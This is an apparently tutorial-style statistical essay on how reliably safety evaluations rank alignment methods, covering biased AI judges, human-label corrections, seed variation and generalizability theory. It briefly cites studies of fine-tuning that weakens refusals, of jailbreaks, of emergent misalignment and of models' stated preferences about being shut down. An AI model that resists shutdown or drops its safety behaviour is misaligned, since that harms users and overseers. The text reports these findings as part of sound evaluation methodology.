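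The number of raters matters as well as the number of ratings. Raters may have consistent tastes, such as a dislike of B's preachy refusals. Suppose these tastes shift the gap between A and B by an amount that varies across raters with a standard deviation of three points. If one person grades all 200 items, the standard error rises from 2.4 to 3.9 points, and the chance of ranking A and B correctly falls from 95% to 85%. If ten people grade 20 items each, the standard error is 2.6 points and the chance is 94%.

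Ideally, the same person grades all methods' responses to an item, without knowing which method produced which. If one rater graded only A's responses and a stricter one graded only B's, the difference in strictness would look like a difference in safety. Different items can go to different people. Andrew Trotman and Dylan Jenkinson even split the documents within a topic among several assessors, and the resulting system ranking had a correlation of 0.986 with the ranking from a single assessor per topic, according to *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*.

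### Why ten calls to one judge are not ten raters

Having an AI judge grade the same response ten times costs very little, but it adds little information if the verdicts are nearly identical. At temperature 0, where a model picks its most likely output, most of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges gave nearly the same verdicts when rerun. Three judges' verdicts changed by 3 to 6%.

The divisor used earlier for related items also works for related ratings. If the errors of any two calls to the judge have a correlation *r*, then *k* calls are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ratings. With *r* = 0.9, ten calls are equivalent to about 1.1. A higher temperature makes the verdicts vary more, and averaging them removes that extra variation but not the judge's bias. If a judge overlooks harmful text after an apology on most calls, the average grade will still be wrong.

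A panel of different models is better than a single model because some of their errors differ. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that panels agreed more with humans and were less sensitive to surface features, especially when they chose the members with those biases in mind. Even the best panels kept some sensitivity, which is unsurprising because nine of the 11 judges favored an apology, and a majority vote among them would too. A panel also can't fix a mistake that all its members share, such as failing to recognize that a technical answer would work.

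### Correcting a judge with human labels

Human labels on a random subset of items can reveal method-dependent error and correct for it, at a lower cost than grading everything by hand. Statisticians call the simplest version a difference estimator:

1. Have the AI judge grade every response from every method.
2. Draw a random subset of items. Have people grade each method's responses to them without seeing the judge's verdicts or the names of the methods.
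3. For each method separately, subtract the judge's failure rate on the subset from the human one.
4. Add that difference to the judge's failure rate on all items.

In the example with 1,000 items, the failure rates measured with the judge were 6.0% for A and 6.4% for B. If people label 300 of those items, in a typical draw they find 36 failures by A, of which the judge flagged 18, and 24 by B, of which it flagged 19. The judge therefore missed 18 of A's failures and 5 of B's. Adding these as a share of the 300 items raises A's rate by 6 points to 12.0% and B's by 1.7 points to 8.1%, which puts the two methods in the right order.

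The correction has to be calculated separately for each method. Across both methods combined, the judge found 124 of 200 failures, or 62%. Dividing both measured rates by 0.62 would give 9.7% for A and 10.3% for B, which would still rank them in the wrong order.

If the judge's misses on the two methods are unrelated, the corrected gap between A and B has a standard error of about 1.7 points, compared with 2.0 points using the 300 human-labeled items alone. Even a judge this inaccurate therefore adds about as much information as 130 more human-labeled items. If it missed only 10% of each method's failures, it would add about as much as 430 more. An AI judge can therefore replace some of the human labeling, and a more accurate judge can replace more of it.

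A small labeled subset may not reveal even a large bias in the judge. Fifty labeled items would contain about six failures by A and four by B, too few to show that the judge misses 50% of A's failures and 20% of B's. Labeling a larger share of the flagged responses finds more failures, but it underrepresents the ones the judge missed, which are all unflagged. If people label all 60 of A's flagged responses and 60 of the 940 unflagged ones, they will find only about four of the 60 missed failures, so the judge will seem to miss 4 out of 64, or 6%, instead of 50%. The sample is still usable if each unflagged label counts about 16 times, because it represents about 16 responses. The same caution applies to the error rates in *AI Security Leaderboard*, because 400 of its 600 examples came from a sample balanced between flagged and unflagged responses.

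The human labels need checking too. The *AI Security Leaderboard* team labeled the examples themselves and included no subject specialists, although judging whether biology instructions would work can require one. They later re-examined every case in which a person and the automated setup had disagreed. Such a review corrects some human errors, but it can only raise the measured agreement, because it skips cases where both made the same mistake. Relabeling some of the agreements as well would show how common these shared mistakes are.

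Researchers can also use labels to train a better judge. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate small model for each search topic on one assessor's judgments, then used it to fill in the missing ones. With 128 labels per topic, these models compared systems better than the common practice of counting unjudged documents as non-relevant, and were more reliable than a prompted general language model. Another reason to use them is that a general model may be biased toward its own ranking decisions when it also serves as the judge.

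A safety team could train a judge on human labels for each category of harm. It would need to set aside some labels to estimate the judge's error rates, because a judge usually does better on the examples it was trained on. Whenever the team adds a new method to the comparison, people also have to label some of that method's responses, since the judge's error rates on older methods may not apply to the new one.

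## How many training runs does each method need?

An evaluation with one training run per method compares two models, and either may be unusually good or bad for its method, even if grading is perfect and the number of test items is unlimited. The only way to find out is to train more models with each method, and training is often the most expensive step to repeat.

### One model is a sample of one

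Each training seed produces a model with its own failure rate, and the method's failure rate is the average over all seeds. Suppose method B averages 8%, but one run produces a model that fails on 11% of items. Testing that model on 10,000 items instead of 100 gives a more precise estimate of the 11%, but it doesn't bring the researcher closer to the 8%.

Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, treat this as a general problem with numbers computed from trained models. They call a seed a replicate, one instance of the randomness to average over, and define the target as the mean over all replicates. Adding more items averages out chance effects that differ from item to item, but it doesn't remove a shift that affects every item in a replicate. For example, a seed can make a model slightly more willing to comply with any request.

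If two methods get *K* runs each and all models face the same *n* items, the standard error of the gap is approximately

√(2σ²/*K* + τ²/*n*),

where σ is the standard deviation between runs of one method and τ is the standard deviation of the paired differences across items. Adding items reduces only the second term.

### Separating training from sampling

Sampling noise also contributes to the score differences between models trained with different seeds. Evaluators can measure it alone by generating several sets of responses from one model. They can measure training noise alone by retraining with several seeds and setting the temperature to 0, which removes sampling noise.

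In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied how fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data can weaken its safety training, a known side effect. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each. For each combination of model and dataset, they trained with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They tested every saved model on the same 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The harmfulness score was the share of requests that the model fulfilled, according to an AI judge.

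They first tested each model five times at a temperature of 0.7. Scores varied more for fine-tuned models than for the original ones, and this chance variation could have changed a researcher's interpretation. They then compared models trained with different seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through Dolly, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

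Sampling can explain only part of that nine-point range. With 440 requests and an average score of about 0.78, sampling gives a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and five results with that standard deviation would typically span less than 5 points. The choice of items contributed nothing, because every model received the same requests. A nine-point range over five runs suggests a total standard deviation of about 3.9 points, which means training contributed a standard deviation of at least 3.3 points. But this was the widest range among 40 combinations of model, dataset, training length and temperature, so typical seed variation must have been smaller.

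The main finding, that fine-tuning made both open models substantially more harmful, held in every combination tested. The effect of temperature was smaller and less certain. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges over five seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one training run could have concluded the opposite.

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a closed model from OpenAI. One run cost $17.42 on Alpaca and $37.95 on Dolly, and they tried five seeds only on Alpaca. Here the fine-tuned models were safer on average than the original, again with large variation between seeds. They suspect that OpenAI adds its own safety measures during or after fine-tuning.

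### Seed variation after preference training

Those experiments used plain fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example responses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, added direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two responses. They took three base models from separate pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets and gave every base model the same safety training with two seeds, which made 150 models. Each model answered about 3,200 harmful prompts 20 times each, so its average score had almost no sampling noise.

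Chang and colleagues found that the pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety-training seed, which changed only the order of the training examples, for 19%. They calculated these shares after correcting for the AI judge's errors. One model's score estimated its dataset's average with a standard error of 3.44 points. If the same shares apply to the uncorrected scores, the safety-training seed alone has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points.

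The datasets' averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the error in one model's score was as large as the differences between datasets. With one model per dataset, 23.4% of pairs of datasets came out in the opposite order from their six-model averages. Two research groups that each trained one model per dataset would disagree more often than that, on about a third of pairs if the scores follow a bell curve.

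The models had only one billion parameters, and the comparison was between pretraining datasets rather than alignment methods. The 2.1-point figure is therefore only a rough guide to how much a preference-training method varies.

### Methods A and B with several runs

If each method's failure rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the earlier example, one run each ranks A and B correctly about 83% of the time, even with unlimited items. With five runs each, the standard error of the gap falls from 4.2 to 1.9 points, and the chance of ranking them correctly rises to 98%.

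A real benchmark adds item error. With 100 items, the item error for A and B is 3.4 points. The total error with one run each is √(4.24² + 3.44²), or about 5.5 points, and the chance of the right order falls to 77%:

| Runs per method | Right order, unlimited items | Right order, 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 77% |
| 2 | 91% | 81% |
| 3 | 95% | 83% |
| 5 | 98% | 85% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 86% |

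The last column can't rise above 88%, the figure for 100 items without seed variation. Its figures are slightly too low, because each new run also produces new responses to the items, and averaging them removes some of the item error. The best split of a fixed budget between runs and items depends on the cost of each.

The result is sensitive to the assumed standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 2.1 points instead of 3, one run per method would give the right order 91% of the time with unlimited items.

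### Why three runs give wide intervals

Among papers that repeat training, many use three seeds. For A and B, three runs each give a standard error of 2.4 points on the gap between them, even with unlimited test items. The standard deviation between runs usually has to be estimated from the same six runs, which widens the 95% interval from 1.96 to 2.78 standard errors on either side, assuming both methods vary equally. The interval then extends about 6.8 points on either side of the observed gap, which is too wide to confirm a four-point difference. With five runs each it extends about 4.4 points, and with ten about 2.8. If the true difference is four points, getting a significant result 80% of the time takes about ten runs per method.

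A standard deviation estimated from only three runs is very imprecise. If the estimate is 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 1 to 13 points. Researchers who compare many methods can get a more precise estimate by pooling the variance across methods. With ten methods and three runs of each, the multiplier falls from 2.78 to 2.09, and the interval for A and B shrinks from 6.8 to 5.1 points on either side. Pooling works only if the run-to-run variation is similar for all the methods.

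Tests that don't assume a bell curve can't give a small p-value when there are very few runs. With three runs per method, there are 20 ways to split the six runs into two groups of three, so even if all three of B's models are safer than all three of A's, a two-sided permutation test gives a p-value of 2/20, or 10%. With four runs per method, the same complete separation gives 2.9%.

### How alignment papers handle seeds

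In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, three times with standard fine-tuning and three times with their own version of it. Their version is meant to stop superficial cues, such as alarming words or the formatting markers around a user's message, from influencing whether a model refuses a request.

One measure was how far the rate of successful defenses against harmful requests fell when the formatting markers were missing. It fell by 23.8 points on average after standard fine-tuning and by 11.9 points with the new method. Every run of the new method did better than every standard run, and a 95% interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 16 points. Wrongful refusals of harmless requests also fell in every run. But the average defense rate with the usual formatting had no stable order:

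| Seed | Standard fine-tuning | DeShortcut-Align |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| 1 | 86.0% | 86.7% |
| 2 | 83.0% | 84.7% |

Standard fine-tuning would have looked 2.6 points better with seed 0 alone and 1.7 points worse with seed 2 alone. The averages are 85.3% and 85.2%, and the 95% interval for the difference extends about 4 points either way.

This design captures variation from the whole fine-tuning step, but only on one small model. Liu and colleagues' main results come from models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and their seed test left out the reinforcement learning version of the method. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from responses it has sampled itself, so a chance event early in training can change what it learns from later. Reinforcement learning runs may therefore vary more than plain fine-tuning runs, but the three fine-tuning seeds aren't evidence either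 way.

In *SHARD*, Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model on improved versions of its own answers to sensitive prompts, to make it more helpful without making it less safe. Training a 70-billion-parameter model took 19.4 of the 20.4 GPU-hours they report for training and testing. They did not have enough compute to retrain every model from several seeds, so they kept two trained models fixed and generated five sets of responses to the same 50 prompts. An AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 89.4% of the time for one model and 70.7% for the other, with standard deviations of 3.9 and 3.1 points.

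Those figures measure sampling noise, and Manoranjan and colleagues say that the test does not replace retraining. Sampling noise is easier to reduce than variation between training runs. With 1,000 similar prompts instead of 50, the 3.9 points would fall to about 0.9, but any difference between training runs would remain.

Differences between seeds in a results table do not always come from differences between training runs. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) has a "seed sensitivity" table that compares two seeds, using 120 prompts and five responses to each. The share of toxic results differed by 0.6 to 0.8 points between seeds for all four versions of Llama-2-7B. One was the unmodified model, which had no safety training to repeat, so its difference must have come from sampling. Sampling may also explain the differences for the other three.

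When training has several stages, researchers have to decide which stage to repeat. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied a method that trains a model on documents about the desired behavior before the usual fine-tuning. They used one seed for most conditions because the extra training was too expensive. For their coding experiments, they calculated 95% intervals from one seed per stage, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

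How much seed variation matters depends on the size of the effect. In one experiment, models chose between following a charter and maximizing profit. Changing 2% of the fine-tuning examples to favor profit cut charter-following from 90% to 13%, a drop too large to be explained by seed variation of a few points. In another experiment, one model's compliance with rules missing from its fine-tuning data rose from 26% to 37% with the extra documents. That result is less certain without a second run.

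Baines and colleagues also tried several seeds for the final fine-tuning stage. Repeating only the last stage takes much less compute, but if every repeat starts from the same intermediate model, random variation from the earlier stage affects them all. Suppose each stage independently contributes a standard deviation of 3 points. One run of both stages then has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Averaging five repeats of the last stage reduces this to 3.3 points, and more repeats cannot bring it below 3.

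### Sharing a base model or a seed

Starting both methods from the same base model removes some of the luck from the comparison. If a pretraining run produced a model that complies too easily, A and B both start with that disadvantage, and it cancels out of the gap to the extent that it affects them equally. With the figures from Chang and colleagues, and a true gap of four points, the comparison would rank the methods correctly about 79% of the time if their base models came from different pretraining runs, and 91% if they shared one.

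A result from one base model applies only to that model. Method B might be better than method A on one base model and no better on another, so a general claim about B requires testing on several. Researchers should apply both methods to each base model and compute the gap between the methods separately for each model.

Using the same seed numbers for both methods is less likely to help. It helps only if the seed affects both methods similarly, for example because the same order of training examples happens to suit both. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5 across seeds, the standard deviation of the gap between them would fall from 4.2 to 3 points.

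But a shared seed doesn't guarantee similar models. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, so it had the same starting weights and order of data. After safety training, they compared how often models failed to refuse each prompt. The correlation between these failure rates was 0.84 for models from the repeated and original runs, barely higher than the 0.81 for runs with different seeds. It was 0.985 for models trained from the same base model. Tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out calculations can make two long runs diverge. Fine-tuning runs are much shorter and may diverge less.

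Using the same seeds for both methods has no drawback, but analyzing the results as pairs can widen the confidence interval. With three seeds per method, pairing leaves only three differences, which raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 2.78 to 4.30. The paired interval is then narrower only if the correlation between the methods' scores is above about 0.58. In Liu and colleagues' three seeds, the correlation between the methods' average defense rates was about 0.15.

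### Bars from minimum to maximum

Fraser and colleagues' error bars extend from the lowest score to the highest. These bars are easy to understand, but they get longer as researchers add training runs. For scores that follow a bell curve, the expected range is 1.7 standard deviations with three runs, 2.3 with five and 3.1 with ten. A team that trains ten models per method will usually publish longer bars than a team that trains three, although its averages are more precise.

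The bars' confidence level also depends on the number of runs. The range of three runs contains the method's median score 75% of the time, the range of five runs 94%, and the range of ten runs 99.8%. A new run will fall outside the range of three earlier runs half the time.

Readers often compare two methods by checking whether their bars overlap, but this can mislead in both directions. If the methods are equally good, their bars will be separate 10% of the time with three runs each. If one method is four points better and both vary by three points, their bars will usually overlap with five runs each, even though the averages will be in the right order 98% of the time.

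Readers can also mistake bars showing one standard deviation for confidence intervals. In the formatting test, standard fine-tuning averaged 23.8 points with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, but the 95% confidence interval for that average extends 5.9 points on either side.

With so few runs, a paper has room to print every score. It should also state how many models the researchers trained, what the seed controlled, and whether the models shared a base model or an intermediate stage. Reporting only the best of five runs would make a method with a standard deviation of 3 points look about 3.5 points better than it is. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be worth more than single runs of five models.

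Averages and bars can both miss the occasional severe failures of a method that usually works. Fraser and colleagues mention emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaves badly on unrelated questions. If a side effect like that appeared in one training run out of ten, three runs would miss it 73% of the time. It would take 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

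## How should a fixed budget be divided among items, raters and training runs?

More items, more raters and more training runs each reduce a different part of an evaluation's error, but all three draw on the same budget. Generalizability theory helps researchers decide how to divide that budget before they spend most of it. Lee Cronbach and colleagues published the first comprehensive account of the theory in 1972. They wrote it for educational and psychological tests, where a typical question is how many essay prompts and graders an exam needs.

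Researchers who use generalizability theory first run a pilot and estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. They use these estimates, called variance components, to predict the reliability of designs they haven't run. Brennan, in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, gives the example of a writing exam with three prompts, two raters and a reliability of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Doubling the number of prompts raises the reliability to 0.82. Classical test theory predicts 0.85 because its formula lumps all error together, as if extra prompts also reduced disagreement between raters about which students write well.

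### Running the pilot

A pilot for alignment methods could work as follows:

1. Train three models with each of five methods.
2. Give all 15 models the same 50 items.
3. Have the same three scorers grade every response.
4. Estimate the variance components from the 2,250 grades, using analysis of variance or a mixed-effects model.

Methods, items and scorers are crossed in this design, which means that every scorer scores every method on every item. Training seeds are nested within methods because each run belongs to only one method. The first runs of methods A and B produce separate models, even if they use the same seed number.

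The methods' average scores in the pilot vary more than the methods themselves do, because error adds variance. Subtracting the estimated error variance from the variance of those averages gives an estimate of the variance component for methods.

### Which components change the order

Item difficulty, a scorer's harshness, and a scorer's extra harshness on certain items shift all methods' scores equally. They therefore don't affect the ranking as long as all methods are tested on the same items and judged by the same scorers.

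The components that can change the order all involve a method or one of its training runs. In the table, *m* stands for method, *k* for training run, *i* for item and *j* for scorer. The design has *K* runs per method, *n* items and *J* scorers:

| Component | Source of the variation | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| σ²(*k*) | Runs of one method differ in overall safety | *K* |
| σ²(*mi*) | Methods have different weak spots among the items | *n* |
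| σ²(*mj*) | Scorers favor different methods | *J* |
| σ²(*ki*) | Runs of one method fail on different items, partly through the luck of sampling | *K* × *n* |
| σ²(*kj*) | Scorers favor particular runs | *K* × *J* |
| σ²(*mij*) | Scorers favor a method on particular items | *n* × *J* |
| σ²(*e*) | Everything else, such as random grading mistakes | *K* × *n* × *J* |

The error variance of a method's mean score, for the purpose of ranking, is the sum of these components after division:

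σ²(δ) = σ²(*k*)/*K* + σ²(*mi*)/*n* + σ²(*mj*)/*J* + σ²(*ki*)/(*Kn*) + σ²(*kj*)/(*KJ*) + σ²(*mij*)/(*nJ*) + σ²(*e*)/(*KnJ*)

The reliability of the ranking, which the theory calls the generalizability coefficient, is

Eρ² = σ²(*m*) / (σ²(*m*) + σ²(δ)),

where σ²(*m*) is the variance between the methods' true average scores. It is 1 when there is no error and 0.5 when the error variance equals the variance between methods. Anyone who wants the failure rates themselves, rather than the ranking, has to add the components for item difficulty and scorer harshness to the error.

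Because training runs are nested within methods, all the variation between runs counts as ranking error. If a seed were lucky for every method, that luck would cancel out of the comparison. But a nested design cannot separate shared luck from luck specific to one method, as Brennan's formulas for nested raters show, so σ²(*k*) includes both.

Each term shrinks only when the sample sizes in its own denominator grow. With one run and one scorer, σ²(*k*) and σ²(*mj*) stay at full size however many items are added, so reliability cannot exceed σ²(*m*) / (σ²(*m*) + σ²(*k*) + σ²(*mj*)).

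### How the theory came to retrieval

Information retrieval researchers had mostly judged test collections by splitting the queries into separate sets and counting how often two sets ranked a pair of systems in opposite orders. *Test theory for assessing IR test collections* (Bodoff and Li, 2007) proposed using variance components instead, so that the builders of a collection could estimate its reliability in advance and decide whether to pay for more queries or more judges. A follow-up, *Test theory for evaluating reliability of IR test collections* (2008), found that adding queries helped more than adding judges, at least where its data were representative.

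The guide to gt4ireval, a software package for these calculations, works through an early TREC collection with 50 topics and the 30 systems left after dropping the worst quarter. Topic difficulty accounts for 68% of the variance, interactions between systems and topics for 25%, and systems for only 7%. The ranking still has a reliability of 0.93, because topic difficulty cancels out when systems are compared and the interaction variance is divided by 50. Reaching 0.95 would take an estimated 69 topics for the ranking and 259 for the systems' absolute scores, which topic difficulty does affect.

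Those estimates are uncertain even with 30 systems and 50 topics. The 95% interval for the estimate of 69 topics runs from 37 to 114. The package builds on 2013 work by Julián Urbano, Mónica Marrero and Diego Martín, who showed that such figures depend strongly on the particular systems and topics in the data. They argued that many TREC collections may be less reliable than researchers had assumed, and that the usual 50 topics are too few even for a stable ranking.

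For a reliability (Eρ²) of 0.95, gt4ireval gives a Kendall's tau of 0.86, which means that about 7% of pairs are in opposite orders. A theoretical calculation also gives 7%. If true scores and errors are both normally distributed, the share of all pairs that an evaluation puts in the wrong order is arccos(√Eρ²)/π. The swap rate between two independent repeats is arccos(Eρ²)/π, or 10% here. The guide advises taking its conversions "with a grain of salt" because they were fitted to past collections.

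Tau can also be estimated directly, without first computing the coefficient. For each pair of systems, Urbano and Marrero use the mean and spread of the paired differences to estimate the probability that the observed order is wrong, then average these probabilities over all pairs. In simulations, the resulting estimate of tau was off by about 0.035 with 50 topics and 0.065 with 10, and was usually too high. It was more accurate than extrapolating from split halves. Like swap rates, these estimates don't account for variation between seeds or between scorers.

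### Three designs that cost the same

The inputs to this example are illustrative. Failure rates are in percentage points, so variances are in squared points:

- The methods' true failure rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, so σ²(*m*) is 16.
- Runs of one method have a standard deviation of 3 points, so σ²(*k*) is 9. This is the figure assumed earlier for methods A and B, and is somewhat above the 2.1 points estimated from Chang and colleagues' experiment.
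- Scorers' preferences for particular methods have a standard deviation of 2 points, so σ²(*mj*) is 4.
- σ²(*mi*) and σ²(*ki*) are 300 each, and σ²(*e*) is 400. These are large because a single item scores either 0 or 100. The two item components together match the paired differences between A and B.
- The other two components are zero.

Each training run costs $200 and each human grade costs $1. The items already exist, and generating responses costs almost nothing. The budget is $2,400 per method:

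| | Many items | Balance | Many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per method | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Items | 1,100 | 200 | 20 |
| Scorers per response | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Spent on training | $200 | $800 | $2,000 |
| Spent on grading | $2,200 | $1,600 | $400 |
| Error variance | 11.7 | 6.4 | 20.4 |
| Reliability | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| A and B in the right order | 80% | 87% | 73% |

The balanced design is clearly the most reliable. With one run, the training seed contributes 9 of the 11.7 units of error variance, and even unlimited items would raise reliability only to 0.59. With ten runs and 20 items, differences in which items each method handles poorly contribute 15 of the 20.4 units.

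Even the balanced design, with a reliability of 0.72, would put about 18% of all pairs of methods in the wrong order, and two independent repeats would order about 25% of pairs differently. The smallest observed gap that would be significant is 1.96 × √(2 × 6.4), or about 7 points, so a four-point lead for B would fall well short.

Spreading the grading over more people again improves reliability at no extra cost. In the table, the same two people grade everything, so their preferences add 4/2 = 2 units of error. With 20 people, two per item, preferences would add only 0.2 units, and reliability would rise from 0.72 to 0.78.

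The best split depends on how much variance items, raters and training runs each contribute, and on what each costs. If the standard deviation between runs were below about 1.4 points, the design with one run and 1,100 items would beat the balanced design. For methods that only change the prompt, all the money can go to items and raters.

If AI judges cut the price of a grade from a dollar to one cent, the budget would cover 11 runs and 900 items with two judges, for a reliability of 0.83. The judges' preferences would then be the largest source of error, so using six judges and 300 items would raise reliability to 0.86. This assumes that AI judges are as independent of each other as human raters are, but AI judges often share biases.

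### Reliable for the models but not for the methods

If the pilot had only one training run per method, the analysis could not separate the variance between methods from the variance between runs, and would count both as real differences between methods. For the design with one run and 1,100 items, the estimated reliability would be (16 + 9) / (16 + 9 + 2.7), or 0.90, instead of 0.58.

The 0.90 is correct for a narrower claim about which of these finished models is safer. The theory calls a source of variation fixed if a repeat of the study would use the same examples of it, and random if a repeat would draw new ones. For this claim the training runs are fixed, so differences between them count as signal. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows the same effect for AI judges with simulated grades of short texts. The reliability of scores from three judges was 0.93 for claims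 about AI judges in general, but 0.98 for claims about the scores those three would give. Kishore asks researchers to state which claim they are making.

The same limit applies to repeated grades or responses. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, had only one score for each combination of conditions, so it could not separate the most complex interaction from random error. In retrieval, Voorhees and colleagues split document collections to get several scores per system and topic. This let them remove the interaction between systems and topics from the error, which narrowed the confidence intervals and made more differences statistically significant. But that interaction is what makes rankings change from one set of topics to another, so it has to stay in the error variance for claims about new topics.

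### What studies of AI judges have found

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured how much extra items can help when one AI judge does the grading. It analyzed 350,000 judgments of chatbot responses to items from three public benchmarks, which measure general quality rather than safety, and one set of its own. When current judges graded each response from 0 to 5, no number of items could bring a single judge's reliability to 0.8 on MT-Bench. On the other three sets, the limit was between 0.83 and 0.93. Including a weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate lowered the limit on MT-Bench from 0.80 to 0.60, so a reliability figure means little unless researchers say which judges they would accept.

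Changing the instructions was cheaper than adding judges. Anand compared a general rubric with MT-Bench's own, which uses a scale from 1 to 10 and gives judges reference answers to some questions. On the same prompts, MT-Bench's rubric cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3. Asking judges which of two responses was better raised the single-judge limit to 0.99, although that estimate rests on only 11 systems. In these pairwise comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, an order bias that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found.

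*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a pilot on AILuminate, a safety benchmark of hazardous requests. Three AI judges graded 141 responses from four models, using several wordings of the judging prompt. Compared with one judge and one wording, three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and grading everything eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On the original budget, using fewer items and more judges would cut it by 9%.

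But those figures describe the error in an average safety score, not in a ranking. The choice of judge accounted for the largest share of the variance, 44%, but part of that comes from differences in harshness, which cancel out when the same judges grade every model. Messing also treated each response as a separate item, so the breakdown doesn't show how much the judges favored particular models. A team that used this breakdown to plan a ranking could spend too much on judges.

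When people label some of the responses to correct an AI judge, the team has to split its budget between those labels and the judge's grades. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives the rule that the share of the error variance that comes from the correction should equal the share of the budget spent on human labels. If labels take 80% of the budget but the correction accounts for only half the variance, the team should buy fewer labels and have the judge grade more items. The paper also recommends more labels when several alignment methods share one correction, though a shared correction would have left A and B in the wrong order in the earlier example.

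Researchers should also check that repeated calls to a judge produce newly generated grades. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges at first returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeats, so the judges seemed perfectly consistent. Even genuine repeats usually help less than using different judges. In Kishore's simulation, five grades from one judge raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while one grade from each of three judges raised it to 0.87.

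### How far to trust the pilot

A variance component estimated from a few examples is very uncertain. Kishore's simulated data had only three judges, and the estimated variance in their harshness was 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.1. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) had only five or six models, and its intervals for reliability across four safety benchmarks ran from zero to 0.75 or higher.

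For alignment methods, the least precise estimate is usually σ²(*m*), because a pilot may contain thousands of grades but only five methods. If a five-method pilot used the balanced design and gave exactly the variance components in the example, the 95% interval for reliability would run from 0.21 to 0.97, even with the error variance known perfectly. With 20 methods, it would still run from 0.51 to 0.87.

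Variance estimates can also be negative, which is impossible for a true variance. If the methods' averages in a pilot have a variance of 5 and the estimated error variance is 6.4, the estimated variance between methods is 5 − 6.4 = −1.4. With the variance components in the example, this would happen in about 11% of pilots that used five methods and the balanced design. Analysts usually set a negative estimate to zero, but that zero means only that the pilot failed to separate the methods from noise, not that the methods are equally good.

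Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, shows how to report such problems. The study used five question formats to ask models about outcomes such as being shut down, and measured how much their stated preferences depended on the format. The estimated variance component for models was negative on four of the 15 outcomes, and Hung names all four. The main results cover only five of the eight models because the other three gave too few usable answers. Among the five, format accounted for 88% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's. To see how much of this could be an artifact, Hung simulated 200 studies in which format had no effect. The same analysis attributed 28% of the variance to format on average, and at most 44%. Leaving out any one model or format kept the observed figure between 78% and 93%.

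A pilot is more useful for choosing a design than for predicting how reliable it will be. In the example, five methods with three runs each would give a 95% interval of roughly 2.1 to 5.3 points for the standard deviation between runs, ignoring item error. The balanced design beats the other two throughout that range. Similarly, in Messing's simulations under standard assumptions, the pilot identified the most useful change to the design every time.

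The smallest detectable gap is also a safer figure to publish than reliability, because it doesn't depend on σ²(*m*), the variance between systems. In Anand's data, the interval for the gap was about 7% on either side of the estimate, while the interval for σ²(*m*) was more than 100%.

Variance components estimated from one set of methods may not apply to the next. When Anand restricted the comparison to ten of the newest models, the systems' share of the variance fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of the four item sets. If the next methods in the example were close variants with a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 4, the balanced design's reliability would fall from 0.72 to 0.39, even with the same error. The error components can also change, for example if a new method makes responses more apologetic and only some of the judges reward that.

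The pilot described earlier would cost $5,250 at the example's prices, compared with $24,000 for a full study of ten methods. Researchers can recover much of the pilot's cost by keeping its 15 trained models and testing them again in the main study. They can then recalculate the components from the full data to check whether the pilot's estimates were close.

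## What goes wrong when the systems that built a test are also ranked by it?

The error estimates so far assume that the items and grades don't depend on the systems being compared, but in many tests they do. People who build search collections use competing systems to choose which documents will be judged by humans, and people who build safety benchmarks often keep the prompts that current models fail. A system used to build a test can then score better or worse than an equally good system that wasn't, and adding more items chosen the same way doesn't remove the difference.

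### How a new search system loses credit

In a pooled collection, assessors judge only the top results of the contributing systems, and the usual scoring counts every other document as non-relevant. Suppose systems P and Q each contribute their top three results for a topic, and someone tests a new system N on the same collection later:

| | P | Q | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | Document 1, relevant | Document 1, relevant | Document 1, relevant |
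| Second result | Document 2, relevant | Document 3, relevant | Document 4, relevant but unjudged |
| Third result | Document 6, not relevant | Document 7, not relevant | Document 5, relevant but unjudged |
| True precision | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Measured precision | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

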